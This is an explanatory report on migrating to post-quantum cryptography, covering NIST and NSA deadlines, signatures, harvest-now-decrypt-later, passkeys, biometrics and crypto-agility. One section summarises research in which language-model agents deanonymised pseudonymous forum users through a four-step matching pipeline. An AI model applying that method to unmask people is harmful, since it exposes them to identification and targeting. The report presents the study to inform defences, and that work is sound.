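| EU coordinated roadmap | EU member states | National plans by end of 2026 | High-risk uses by end of 2030 | Medium-risk uses by end of 2035 |

In October, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) published NIST IR 8547, the final version of the plan that Moody and colleagues drafted in 2024. NIST lets an organisation use a "deprecated" algorithm if it judges and accepts the risk itself, but not a "disallowed" one. The draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes after 2030. The final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026).

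NIST had earlier planned to ban those weaker keys from the start of 2031. The draft by Moody and colleagues proposed deprecating them instead, so that organisations could keep using them while they moved to post-quantum algorithms. A strict deadline for a small improvement can leave organisations less time for a larger one.

CNSA 2.0 is the National Security Agency's list of approved algorithms for classified and military systems. For general use it allows only the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). The first deadline is 1 January 2027, when new purchases for these systems must start to comply, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026).

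Many other countries have their own migration dates. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counts 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep choosing earlier dates.

The US dates are ambitious by the standards of past migrations. NIST published its algorithms in August 2024, so its own range of 10 to 20 years would put full use between 2034 and 2044. The order gives the most important systems a little over seven years for signatures. NIST wrote that the deadlines "leave little margin" (quoted in Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

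Preparation has been slow. On 6 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that none of 24 large agencies had fully addressed three preparatory practices. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) lists gaps in expertise, inventories, funding and plans for testing. An agency that doesn't know where it uses cryptography can't estimate its own *y*. The audit came early, about two weeks before the agencies' migration plans were due, but Congress had passed a law in 2022 on preparing for this migration.

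The dates may move again. After AI companies disclosed weaknesses in some current cryptography, NIST urged organisations on 3 December 2026 to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and called for its projections to be reassessed. It had not published a faster timetable by 5 December, so the October dates still applied.

### What organisations have replaced so far

Post-quantum key establishment has spread quickly. In early 2024 only about 2% of connections to Cloudflare used it. By late 2026 Cloudflare reported 73% for human visitors. That figure covers only connections between visitors' browsers and Cloudflare, and a website's own server behind Cloudflare may still use older cryptography. It also doesn't measure adoption in payment terminals, office door systems or companies' internal software. Still, the rise took under three years, much less than 10 to 20 years.

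Signatures are far behind, and the certificates on those same connections are still classical. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, found the same split in the capabilities available to federal agencies, with key exchange shipping and signatures lagging (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*).

Some large companies intend to finish migrating well before governments require it. Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft have set 2029 as the date for full migration, according to Coker, and Apple, Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Meta have begun adding NIST's algorithms to their products. Full migration has to include signatures, so the three companies with a 2029 target have about three years to complete a change that has hardly begun on the public web.

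### Why signatures are slower

Signatures are behind partly because engineers chose to deal with key establishment first. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, but this attack doesn't work on logins. Valsorda argues that since the disclosures of December 2026, post-quantum authentication can no longer wait. But signatures would take longer to migrate even if engineers had started on both at the same time.

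Only two parties need to agree on a method of key establishment, and they can choose again for each connection. The browser offers the server both a classical method and a post-quantum one. If the server supports the combination, the two sides carry out both exchanges and combine the results into one key, which is called a hybrid key exchange. Otherwise they use the classical method alone, and the visitor notices nothing. A few companies write most of the world's browsers and run much of its cloud infrastructure, so changing their default settings upgraded billions of connections. Each upgraded connection is immediately safe from later decryption, even if the rest of the internet has not upgraded.

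A website can't switch to a post-quantum certificate on its own. A certificate authority has to issue the certificate, and the authority needs hardware that can protect the new kind of key. The browser also has to recognise a new trust anchor. Even then, the site may be no safer than before.

Hurst explains that everyone who still trusts an old root is at risk, including people whose software already trusts its replacement. Suppose a bank obtains a post-quantum certificate, and its customers' browsers accept it. The browsers also still trust a classical root so that they can connect to older websites. An attacker who can forge classical signatures makes a certificate in the bank's name that leads back to that root. The browser finds the certificate valid and connects the customer to the attacker, even though the bank has a post-quantum certificate.

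Post-quantum certificates protect websites from impersonation only once browsers stop accepting the old trust anchors, and browsers can't do that until nearly every website has moved. Post-quantum key establishment protects each connection that uses it, so if 73% of connections do, roughly 73% are safe from later decryption. But if browsers still accepted old certificates after 73% of websites had moved, an attacker who could forge classical signatures could impersonate any website, including those that had moved. A browser could remember which sites have moved and refuse old certificates for them, but it would first need a reliable way to learn which ones they are.

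The size of the new keys and signatures is a further obstacle. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, lists a 3,072-bit RSA signature at 384 bytes and a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA at 2,420 bytes. A browser commonly receives about five signatures and two public keys when it connects to a site. Together they take up less than 3 kilobytes with RSA keys of that length and nearly 15 with that version of ML-DSA. That is a lot to send at the start of a connection, while both sides are waiting. The new keys and signatures may not fit at all on a smart card or a small sensor.

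Replacing the cryptographic hardware that people use to log in adds another delay. US federal employees carry identity cards that hold private keys, and the agencies need new cards, readers and software to issue and check the cards. Vought's memo sets up a working group on this transition, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, is testing doors and computer logins that accept post-quantum credentials.

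Passkeys are easier to migrate in one respect, because each one works for a single site and doesn't depend on a certificate authority. But the customer's device has to create a new key, and the bank has to store the new public key and then delete the old one. Until the bank deletes the old key, an attacker who can forge signatures under it can still get in. Some customers will have lost the device or won't respond, and will have to enrol again through account recovery. A hurried migration could therefore push many customers at once through the knowledge questions, voice checks and face checks that AI imitation weakens most.

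### Applying this to identity checks

For some identity checks, the threat date has already passed. If voice clones can pass a bank's voice check, the bank should set *z* to zero. It can no longer start in time, but it can still shorten *y*, the migration period during which impostors can get in.

The shelf life *x* of a face check is in one sense close to zero, as with a login, because a check that was sound in 2022 remains sound even if better fakes exist in 2026. But if an impostor passes the check after the threat date, the resulting account or credential remains valid long after the organisation has replaced the check. The organisation then has to find the accounts it opened between the threat date and the replacement, and verify those people again.

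The advice to begin with an inventory applies almost unchanged to identity systems. In GovCIO Media's *How Federal Agencies Should Prepare for PQC Migration*, NIST's Dustin Moody tells agencies to find out where they use cryptography before they rank their systems and assign teams. Vought recommends software that searches program code and network traffic for old algorithms, because manual searches miss too much. An identity team needs a list of every way into an account, including the recovery routes, and the assumptions behind each one. Software can help less with this, because a scanner can't detect that staff at one branch reset passwords for callers whose voices they recognise. Somebody has to ask the staff or make test calls.

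The same team can measure its migration time with a pilot instead of guessing. The executive order directs NIST to migrate some of its own systems as a pilot by the end of 2027, before most agencies reach their main deadlines. A bank could move one group of customers from voice recognition to passkeys and record how long it takes to reach half of them, nine-tenths and the last few. The history of SHA-1 suggests that the last few will take a large share of the time. They may be the customers the bank most needs to avoid locking out, such as people without a recent phone.

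An organisation can shorten *y* most cheaply when it buys new products. The National Security Agency warned that buying products without post-quantum protection could mean expensive hardware replacement later, as Matishak and Martin reported. The executive order calls for a rule that would make federal contractors comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to hurry. Hurst suggests asking a vendor to demonstrate how to change the algorithm that a device uses to check its own software. If the vendor would have to replace the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. A buyer of remote identity checks could ask how long it would take to switch off the face comparison and read the passport chip instead, and write the answer into the contract.

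The experience with trust anchors suggests that a migration is finished only when the old method no longer works. If 95% of a bank's customers have passkeys but the bank still accepts a password when a passkey fails, a criminal with a copy of the login page can still ask for the password. The bank has then protected hardly any of those customers from a determined attacker. The share of accounts that no longer accept a password would be a better measure of progress than the share with passkeys.

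Closing a route all at once would lock people out, but NIST's stages allow a gradual closure. A bank could first deprecate voice recognition, keeping it for requests such as an account balance and making a named manager responsible for the risk. It could immediately disallow voice recognition for recovering an account or registering a new phone, where a mistake gives an attacker lasting access. Before it closes the old route, the bank has to set up another way in for customers who can't use the replacement, such as showing a passport at a branch.

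## Collecting data now to exploit it later

Closing an old login route protects an account from that day on, but it does not recover anything attackers copied earlier. For encrypted data, this is a large part of the case for hurrying. "Harvest now, decrypt later" is an argument with four premises:

1. Attackers can collect the data today.
2. The data will keep its value for years.
3. The ability to exploit it will arrive within those years.
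4. Later upgrades cannot protect copies that attackers already hold.

If all four hold, waiting for the threat date means losing data that an earlier migration would have protected.

### Testing the premises on encrypted traffic

Attackers can copy encrypted traffic without knowing how to break the encryption. Mothukuri and Parizi describe attackers who intercept network links, or manipulate internet routing so that traffic passes through a network they control. Storing the copies is cheap. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of very large archives has fallen by roughly 95% since 2010. The paper leaves out the cost of getting access to the traffic, which may require tapping a fibre cable or securing an internet provider's cooperation. The first premise is therefore safe to assume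 for a large government but doubtful for most criminals.

Blanco-Romero and colleagues also checked that recorded traffic contains everything an attacker with a quantum computer will need to decrypt it. No quantum computer can compute the private keys yet, so they modified encryption software to log those keys. With the logged keys and the captured traffic, they decrypted sessions in all four protocols they tested, which together cover most web browsing and remote access to servers.

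How much one broken key reveals depends on the protocol. In an older kind of web connection, the browser encrypted a secret under the server's permanent RSA key, and anyone who obtains that key can read every recorded session that used it. Modern connections normally create fresh keys each time, so an attacker has to break them one by one. *Harvest Now Decrypt Later*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Mascelli and Rodden, 2025), cites an estimate that a quantum computer could factor a 2,048-bit RSA key in less than a week. At one key a week, a single machine might expose all the recorded traffic of 52 older servers in a year, but only 52 connections to modern ones. The first owners of such a machine will probably choose their targets carefully, and few will choose an ordinary customer's bank session. Attackers could be less selective if someone found a way to break keys on ordinary computers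 with little computing power.

Most traffic loses its value within days, but some stays valuable for decades. QNu Labs (2026), which sells quantum-security products, cites the American project VENONA (1943 to 1980). Its analysts were still reading Soviet wartime messages decades after the war, and the messages exposed the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet agent. VENONA supports the second premise but not the third, because the analysts exploited a Soviet mistake in duplicating key material rather than waiting for a better machine.

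Whether attackers can decrypt collected data in time to exploit it depends on how long the data stays sensitive. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite expert surveys that give roughly even odds of a quantum computer breaking 2,048-bit RSA within 15 years. That probably puts a medical record that stays sensitive for 25 years at risk, but probably not a payment card number that expires in three. Valsorda infers from the US government's December warning about AI-found weaknesses that the wait could be much shorter for connections that use the most common elliptic curves.

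The fourth premise is the firmest. A bank can upgrade its servers next year, but, as Hurst points out, anyone who recorded its traffic today will still have the recording. Mascelli and Rodden make the same point about Bitcoin, whose transaction record anyone can download. The network could secure future payments by adopting post-quantum cryptography, but someone with an old copy of the record could still uncover whatever the old cryptography hid. Mascelli and Rodden know of no complete remedy.

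A recorded password is an exception to the premise because its owner can change it, which makes the copy useless. A diagnosis or a date of birth can't be changed this way.

### The evidence that anyone is harvesting

Officials have become more definite about harvesting without publishing much evidence for it. In 2023 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies warned that attackers "could" target sensitive information now, according to the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). The White House called harvesting a "risk" in its order of June 2026. By December the NSA was saying that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information", in a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The NSA names no adversary and gives no example in that passage.

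Claims from outside government are no better documented. Tech Monitor quotes one person who calls harvesting "a sensible working assumption". Andersen Cheng, who founded a company that sells protection against harvesting, told the same outlet that the heads of several Western intelligence agencies have warned it is happening.

The best documentary evidence concerns the United States itself. A federal statute published on govinfo generally limits how long agencies may keep certain intercepted communications to five years, but exempts enciphered ones. The NSA's (2021) rules for one of its main surveillance programmes similarly let analysts keep messages that appear to be encrypted for as long as they are trying to break them or find them useful for breaking others. Once they decrypt a message, a new five-year limit begins. An older NSA records schedule, held by the National Archives, lets staff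 keep intercepted traffic while it may be useful in code-breaking research, with a review every five years.

Under these rules, one government may lawfully store messages until it can read them. The rules don't show how much it stores or what its rivals do, though at least one rival has probably had the same idea.

People often explain the lack of public cases by saying that nobody would notice harvesting, which is largely right. A passive tap copies traffic without changing it and, as Blanco-Romero and colleagues note, leaves no forensic trace. The victim might find out only when somebody used the information, perhaps decades later. We would therefore expect few public cases whether harvesting was common or rare, so their absence is weak evidence that it is rare and can't be used to argue that it is common.

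A defender has to act on a guess, and the more money and effort the action takes, the better the guess needs to be. Switching on hybrid key exchange in current software takes little of either, so even a small chance that someone is recording data justifies it. An organisation that would have to replace thousands of devices should first establish that they carry information worth keeping secret for decades.

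### Recorded logins and later forgery

An attacker might record a customer's passkey login today and break the passkey's cryptography in ten years. The recording would not help, because the login signed a challenge that the bank used only once. Breaking the cryptography would let the attacker sign new challenges, but that requires only the public key, and the bank would reject the signatures if it had deleted that key by then.

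Recording a server's certificate doesn't help an attacker either. In TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections, someone who later breaks the certificate's key still can't read old sessions.

The other contents of a session may be worth harvesting. A password sent over a classical connection will work until the customer changes it, and the answer to a security question may work for life. Identity proofing exposes even more, because the applicant sends a passport scan, a video of their face and a date of birth, most of which will still describe them in 20 years. An organisation that can't upgrade everything at once should therefore protect its enrolment connections before its passkey logins, even though customers log in far more often than they enrol.

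The danger with a long-lived signature is later forgery, which doesn't require an attacker to collect anything first. For example, a borrower might digitally sign a 30-year mortgage in 2026. If an attacker learns to forge the signature in 2040, they can write a contract with different terms, date it 2026 and attach a signature that passes every check. A court could not tell from the signatures which contract was real.

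The lender can prevent this if it acts before the forgery becomes possible. In 2030, for example, it could hash each genuine contract and have a trusted outside party sign and date the list of hashes using a post-quantum algorithm. The hash of a contract forged in 2040 would not be on the list. A timely upgrade can protect an old signature, though it can't make a leaked message secret again.

Passports are harder to protect in this way. Border officers and banks may rely on the signature in a passport chip for ten years. If criminals became able to forge that signature halfway through, they could make a chip with any name and photograph, and passport readers that trusted the government's old key would accept it. The government could revoke the key, but then every genuine passport that relied on it would fail too. Governments therefore need to start using post-quantum signatures well before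 the threat date.

Keys in security hardware are also hard to replace. Many organisations identify their laptops and servers by a private key inside a security chip called a TPM. According to *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and one elliptic curve. Organisations that rely on these chips must therefore replace hardware to move to ML-DSA.

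The damage from a forgery also depends on whose key the attacker breaks. Garrett points out that an attacker who breaks a website's key can impersonate only that site, while one who breaks the key of an intermediate certificate authority, which issues certificates to websites, can impersonate any site. For the same reason, an organisation should replace the key that issues its staff credentials before the keys of individual staff.

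### Voices, faces and documents already in attackers' hands

Attackers can collect recordings of voices and faces far more easily than encrypted traffic, because people publish them. A voice or face changes slowly, so a recording stays useful for years, and deleting the original video does not remove copies that attackers have saved. The tests of cloned voices showed that AI can already exploit such recordings.

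The fourth premise holds for some uses of a recording but not for others. A bank can stop accepting voices as authentication, after which no recording of a customer will open an account. The recording is then like the public key of a passkey that the bank has deleted. But the bank can't stop the customer's parents from trusting the customer's voice, so an attacker can still use it to phone them and ask for money.

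Stolen biometric databases can also be used to identify people years later. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records, disclosed that hackers had taken the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people. It said the ability to misuse them was limited at the time but could change as technology evolved, which closely matches the third premise. Even if the government stops using fingerprints to open its doors, a foreign border agency could still compare a visitor's prints with the stolen ones and learn that the visitor once applied for a sensitive job.

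Storing only biometric templates, the lists of numbers that software derives from a face or finger, protects customers less than it seems to. Companies sometimes reassure customers that they keep these templates and not the images, but researchers have trained neural networks to reconstruct a face from its template closely enough to fool face-matching software.

Documents are easier to replace. A passport expires, and its owner can get a new one with a different number. But a company that sees only a photograph of a document often can't check whether the issuer has cancelled it. The name, date of birth and portrait also remain useful to a fraudster after the document expires. With image-generation software, a fraudster can turn one stolen scan into many plausible photographs of the same document.

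Some leaked personal details stay useful longer than others. A recent payment is useless as a security question within months, while a mother's maiden name never changes. A bank can stop accepting either as proof of identity, so the fourth premise fails for its own accounts. The premise still holds for persuasion, because a caller who knows someone's employer, mortgage lender and children's school will sound credible whatever the bank does. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents compiled comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets from public information. The agents then wrote phishing emails that people clicked on about as often as those written by human experts.

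### Linking pseudonymous writing to its author

People who write under a pseudonym have long relied on the effort it takes to identify them. An investigator might work out a name from mentions of a job, a town and a hobby, but this could take hours for each person. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models reduce that effort enough to identify people in bulk.

They needed people whose identities they could verify, so they used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The task was to find each person's account among about 89,000, in four steps:

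1. A language model summarised each account's posts as a short biography.
2. Software converted the biographies into lists of numbers, so that similar ones could be found quickly, and picked the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. One model chose the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model compared that account with the profile.
4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the attacker kept only the matches above a threshold.

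The researchers measured precision, the share of the attacker's matches that were correct, and recall, the share of all the people that the attacker correctly identified. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1%, or about 445 people correctly identified, with four or five wrong matches. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymised Netflix ratings, had a recall of 0.1%. The numerical search without the models' judgement reached 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the models reasoning about the shortlist.

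In another test, the team gave an AI agent a description of each of 338 Hacker News users and let it search the web for their real names. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly (67% recall at 90% precision) and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

These figures probably overstate the risk to someone who is trying to hide. Everyone in both tests had openly linked their account to their real name, and people who do that may also share more details about their lives. Every LinkedIn profile in the larger test also had a matching account, while a real attacker often wouldn't know whether one existed.

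In a smaller test, Lermen and colleagues used interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing to protect the interviewees. They ran their agent on the 33 scientists who talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine of these correct, although they had no confirmed identities to check against.

Pseudonymous writing meets all four premises. Anyone can archive a public forum, an author may need to stay hidden for life, the capability already exists, and deleting an account does not remove its posts from other people's archives. The risk grows as the author writes more. The team tested this on Reddit users who discussed films, splitting each person's comments into two sets and trying to match them. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% for those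 who had mentioned ten or more. An attacker can also run a better model on the same archive next year, even if the author has stopped writing by then.

### Keeping less, and relying on what can be replaced

The other three collections meet all four premises only for some harms. An organisation can stop attackers from entering accounts with any existing copy of a stolen face or birth date by changing what it accepts. But that change can't stop them from using the data to learn who someone is or to deceive a relative. Similarly, upgrading signatures can stop future forgeries, but upgrading encryption can't restore lost secrecy.

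The surest protection against the second kind of harm is not to have the data. An identity provider that reads a passport chip can record that the signature was valid, when it checked, and the few details it needs, without keeping a scan or a face video. It should also record which method it used, in case it has to recheck those customers later. Anti-money-laundering laws often require banks to keep some identity records for years, and fraud teams like to compare new faces with old ones. A bank may therefore be unable to delete everything, but it can distinguish the records the law requires from those it keeps out of habit.

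Deleting face videos sooner reduces how many a single theft can expose. Suppose a provider checks a million people a year at a steady rate. If it keeps their videos for seven years, a thief can take seven million. If it deletes each video after 30 days, the thief can take about 82,000. This works only if the provider also deletes its backups and its suppliers delete their copies, and it doesn't protect people whose videos have already been stolen.

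A bank doesn't need to hold biometrics for everyday logins. With a passkey, the customer's phone can compare a face or fingerprint with a template stored on the phone, and the bank never receives the biometric. Someone who steals the bank's login database gets public keys, which are useless against current accounts until attackers can break the cryptography. The bank can replace the keys before then.

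The main advantage of keys, passwords and recovery codes over biometrics is that an organisation such as a bank can replace them as often as necessary. It is reasonable to use a face to unlock a phone that the customer is holding, but an organisation that accepts a face remotely as proof of identity is relying on something that attackers may already have copied and that the customer can never change.

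None of this protects text that is already public. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit bulk downloads and detect automated copying, which would make new archives harder to build. They doubt that AI companies can reliably block the attack itself, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. An organisation that plans to publish redacted interviews or support conversations can first ask a current model to identify the people in them. If the model fails, the reassurance is weak, because the text will still be available when better models arrive.

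## Agility: designing systems so that parts can be replaced

Replacing a cryptographic algorithm is harder than replacing a key, because programs, devices and other organisations may all depend on the algorithm. Crypto-agility is the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms in working systems without losing security or interrupting service. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a similar definition in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a white paper that NIST published in December 2025 as CSWP 39. They expect further replacements after the post-quantum one, so an organisation that becomes agile now should find the later ones cheaper.

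### What agility adds to patching

An organisation can patch its software every week without being agile. A patch usually corrects the code for a calculation without changing the form of the keys or messages, so the software's maker can do the work alone. A new algorithm needs new keys, usually of a different size, and everyone who exchanges messages with the system must be able to process them. For example, a program that reserved 100 bytes for each signature would have ample room for an elliptic-curve signature, but the smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, so somebody would have to redesign the storage.

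Supporting many algorithms is not enough either, because old ones also have to be removed. The cipher Triple DES came into use in 1999 as a stopgap. Its successor, AES, became a standard in 2001, but NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024. For much of that time, plenty of software could run both ciphers. Administrators hesitate to switch off an old algorithm because some users may no longer be able to connect. Barker and colleagues therefore include removal in their definition of agility. They say a protocol should support the addition of new algorithms without cutting users off from each other, and should also prevent the use of vulnerable ones.

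### How agile systems are built

Agility depends on the same inventory as a migration. Barker and colleagues advise organisations to build this inventory around their most critical data. It should also record what it would take to change each item listed. A web server may need one new line in a settings file, while a door controller may need a new circuit board.

In an agile protocol, messages and keys carry an algorithm identifier, a short label such as a number from a public registry, so that programs can tell which algorithm is in use. Without one, the protocol's version number has to imply the algorithm, and changing the algorithm means waiting for a standards body to publish a new version. A label can name one algorithm or a set with one of each type. With four methods of key establishment, four signature algorithms and three ciphers, designers need 11 labels to name each algorithm separately,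 but 48 to name every possible set. Separate labels are easier to extend, though each program must work out which combinations are acceptable.

Two parties use these identifiers to negotiate. One sends a list of the algorithms it supports, and the other picks one that it also supports and its policy allows. The parties need at least one algorithm in common, so standards bodies often name one that every product must include. If standards bodies name it in a companion document, they can change the choice without rewriting the protocol. Email senders can't negotiate like this because the recipient may be offline. In S/MIME, a standard for secure email, a user's software can instead tell correspondents which algorithms it handles, in order of preference.

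Inside an organisation, a cryptographic interface keeps applications from depending on a particular algorithm. For example, a payroll program can call a library to encrypt a file, and the library uses the algorithm specified in the administrator's policy. The administrator can then change the algorithm without changing the payroll program. The policy can also block new encryption with Triple DES but still let staff open files already encrypted with it. Some older systems lack such an interface and have cryptography scattered through their code. For these, Barker and colleagues describe a gateway, a separate device that intercepts the system's traffic and protects it with modern cryptography.

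A hybrid combines an old algorithm with a new one, so an organisation can adopt the new one before it fully trusts it. An attacker has to break both to read traffic protected by hybrid key exchange. A hybrid signature is a pair of signatures, and the receiver must require both to be valid. If the receiver accepts either one alone, an attacker needs to break only the weaker algorithm.

Hybrids can lead to a second migration when the old algorithm is no longer worth keeping. But an elliptic-curve signature adds only about 64 bytes to ML-DSA's 2,420, so some designers may never remove it. The National Security Agency used to advise against hybrids, but its December 2026 advisory accepts them for key exchange. Valsorda reads this as a sign of urgency, since the most widely available post-quantum method is a hybrid.

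Agility is hardest to achieve in hardware, because most chips' circuits can't be changed after manufacture. A phone's owner can swap its SIM card, but a security chip soldered into a laptop usually stays there until the laptop is replaced. If updates are impossible, Barker and colleagues advise designers to choose the most conservative version of each algorithm and assess whether it will stay secure for the device's whole lifetime.

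Barker and colleagues also outline a four-tier maturity model, adapted from NIST's general cybersecurity framework. In a "partial" organisation, each team chooses its own cryptography. A "risk-informed" one has a management-approved policy that not every team follows. A "repeatable" one uses automated tools to find old algorithms and regularly tests its ability to change them. In an "adaptive" one, executives track agility alongside other business risks. These tiers mostly describe management habits, so an organisation could score well without knowing how long a replacement would take. Barker and colleagues also suggest measuring the time and cost of migrating, which would probably reveal more.

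### What agility costs

In a downgrade attack, an attacker on the network interferes with the negotiation. For example, when a browser offers a server one strong method and one weak one, the attacker can delete the strong one from the list. The server then accepts the weak one, and neither side knows that they could have used the strong one. The usual defence is to authenticate the negotiation. In TLS 1.3, the signature that proves the server's identity also covers the list of methods as the server received it. If an attacker has altered the list, the signature does not match what the browser sent.

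This defence fails if the authentication leaves something out. Many servers still accepted a deliberately weak form of Diffie-Hellman, a leftover from 1990s US export rules, when researchers published the Logjam attack in 2015. In the version of TLS then in use, the server's signature did not cover the choice of method, so an attacker could switch the connection to the weak form, break it while the browser waited, and forge the final confirmation. Hardly anyone had needed the weak option for years, and servers that had removed it were safe from this attack.

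Agility also makes systems more complicated. Programmers must test every option, and bugs can go unnoticed for a long time in code that rarely runs. Barker and colleagues advise developers to check which options people use and remove the others. Two well-tested algorithms based on different mathematics, with a rehearsed way to add a third, are probably safer than ten that nobody has reviewed recently.

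Because post-quantum signatures are large, adopting them can require more redesign than changing an algorithm label. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) describes a plan to move websites to Merkle tree certificates. A certificate authority signs a summary of a large batch of certificates, and browsers can obtain that summary in advance. A website then needs only a short series of hashes to prove that its certificate belongs to the batch. For a million certificates, the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, about a quarter the size of a small ML-DSA signature. The site must still send its own public key and sign the connection.

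Some equipment rejects messages it does not recognise. When engineers tested early versions of TLS 1.3, certain firewalls and similar devices dropped connections that announced a new version number. The designers had to make TLS 1.3 look like an older version. Its opening message still carries the old number, and the real one is in an extension that older equipment ignores.

Post-quantum key exchange failed with some servers because their programmers had assumed that a browser's first message would always arrive in one network packet. The public key for the commonly used version of ML-KEM takes 1,184 bytes, which often pushes that message into a second packet. Chrome guards against some failures of this sort by adding random, meaningless values to its list of algorithms. A server that can't ignore unfamiliar values then fails during ordinary use, so its maker can fix it before a real new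 algorithm arrives.

### Making replacement routine

Web certificates show how regular practice makes replacement easier. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, adopted a plan to cut the maximum lifetime of a public website's certificate from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (Helme, *shorter certificates are coming*). Authorities will also have to confirm more often that an applicant controls the web address, because they will be able to reuse each check for only 10 days.

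With certificate lifetimes limited to 47 days, a website needs about eight certificates a year, so its owner has to automate renewal. Once renewal is automatic, a certificate authority can change its algorithm and replace the old certificates as they expire. All of them will expire within 47 days, compared with more than a year under the previous limit.

A change Google announced on 3 December 2026 is already testing this. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting public certificates from any authority that uses a key on P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve whose strength is now in doubt. About one in four unexpired certificates depends on such a key, according to a count in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). Nearly all of them expire before the deadline, so most website owners will receive a suitable certificate at their next renewal and notice nothing. The authorities,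 however, need to change their own keys within days, as Garrett points out, because a 90-day certificate issued after mid-December would still be valid on the deadline.

If the plan works, it will replace a quarter of the web's certificates in just over three months, whereas the move away from SHA-1 took more than a decade. This comparison makes the new system look somewhat better than it is, because browsers already support the alternatives, P-384 and RSA. The new limits also don't apply to the root certificates that browsers trust, which can last for decades, or to certificates that companies issue for internal use, and passkeys have no expiry date.

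### Changing the signature algorithm of a passkey

Most passkeys sign with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm, on the P-256 curve. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that every YubiKey 5, a widely used USB security key, supports this combination. Suppose a bank wants to move its customers to ML-DSA.

When a customer registers a passkey, the bank sends a list of acceptable algorithms in order of preference. Each algorithm has a number, such as −7 for ECDSA with P-256 or −48 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. The customer's device chooses one that it supports, creates a key pair and returns the public key with the algorithm's number. The bank stores both along with an identifier for the passkey. The two sides don't negotiate again, because at each login the bank looks up the stored key and uses the algorithm recorded with it.

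The bank can't convert an old key into a new one, because ML-DSA needs a different kind of private key, and only the customer's device or password manager can create it. Passwords are easier in this respect. A website that wants to store them under a stronger hash function can do so at the next login, when the customer types the password, without the customer noticing. To change a passkey's algorithm, the customer has to approve a new registration:

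1. The bank updates its software to verify ML-DSA and makes room for public keys of 1,312 bytes, where P-256 needed 65. It puts −48 at the top of its list and keeps −7 below it.
2. The customer signs in with the old passkey, and the bank asks for a new one. Such a request normally names the customer's existing passkeys so that the device won't create a duplicate. The bank has to leave the old passkey out, or the device may refuse.
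3. The device creates an ML-DSA key pair, the customer approves with a fingerprint or PIN, and the bank stores the new public key beside the old one.
4. After the customer has signed in successfully with the new passkey, the bank deletes the old public key.
5. On a date it has announced, the bank refuses every remaining P-256 passkey.

The bank has to plan for interruptions. On many devices, a new passkey overwrites an existing one for the same account. If the connection drops before the bank stores the new public key, the customer has lost the old passkey and the bank doesn't recognise the new one. Websites can accept several passkeys for each account, so a second one on another device prevents a lockout.

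Deleting old keys one account at a time protects each customer as soon as they have moved. Websites can't do this with certificates, because a browser that still trusts an old root remains exposed whichever certificate a site uses. The bank still has to finish moving customers before the threat date, because it uses the old passkey to decide who may register the new one. An attacker who could forge P-256 signatures and had a customer's public key from a leaked database could sign in as the customer and register their own ML-DSA passkey. After the threat date, the bank would need other evidence of a customer's identity before registering a new passkey.

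*Opaque, Interoperable Passkey Records (and a Go API)* (Valsorda, 2026) proposes a standard text format for the passkey records that websites keep. A site could switch to different passkey software without losing its customers' registrations. This would remove one obstacle to agility, but a new algorithm would still require a new key from every customer. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use. If 1% were not replaced, websites would have to handle 50 million some other way.

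### Security keys and chips that can't change

A company can add ML-DSA to a password manager through a software update, but not to a YubiKey, because nobody can change the device's firmware after manufacture. Petersson recalls that when researchers found a flaw in 2024 in a chip that many YubiKeys used, the full remedy was a new device. Newer YubiKeys, with firmware 5.6 or later, can also use the stronger curve P-384 for passkeys, but only if the website offers it, which customers generally can't make it do.

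If a customer's security key can't produce ML-DSA signatures, the bank can ask them to buy a new one or use a passkey on their phone. It shouldn't leave the old key on the account indefinitely. Exempting a few thousand customers for a year may be reasonable, but they remain exposed, and they may include administrators, who tend to use hardware keys.

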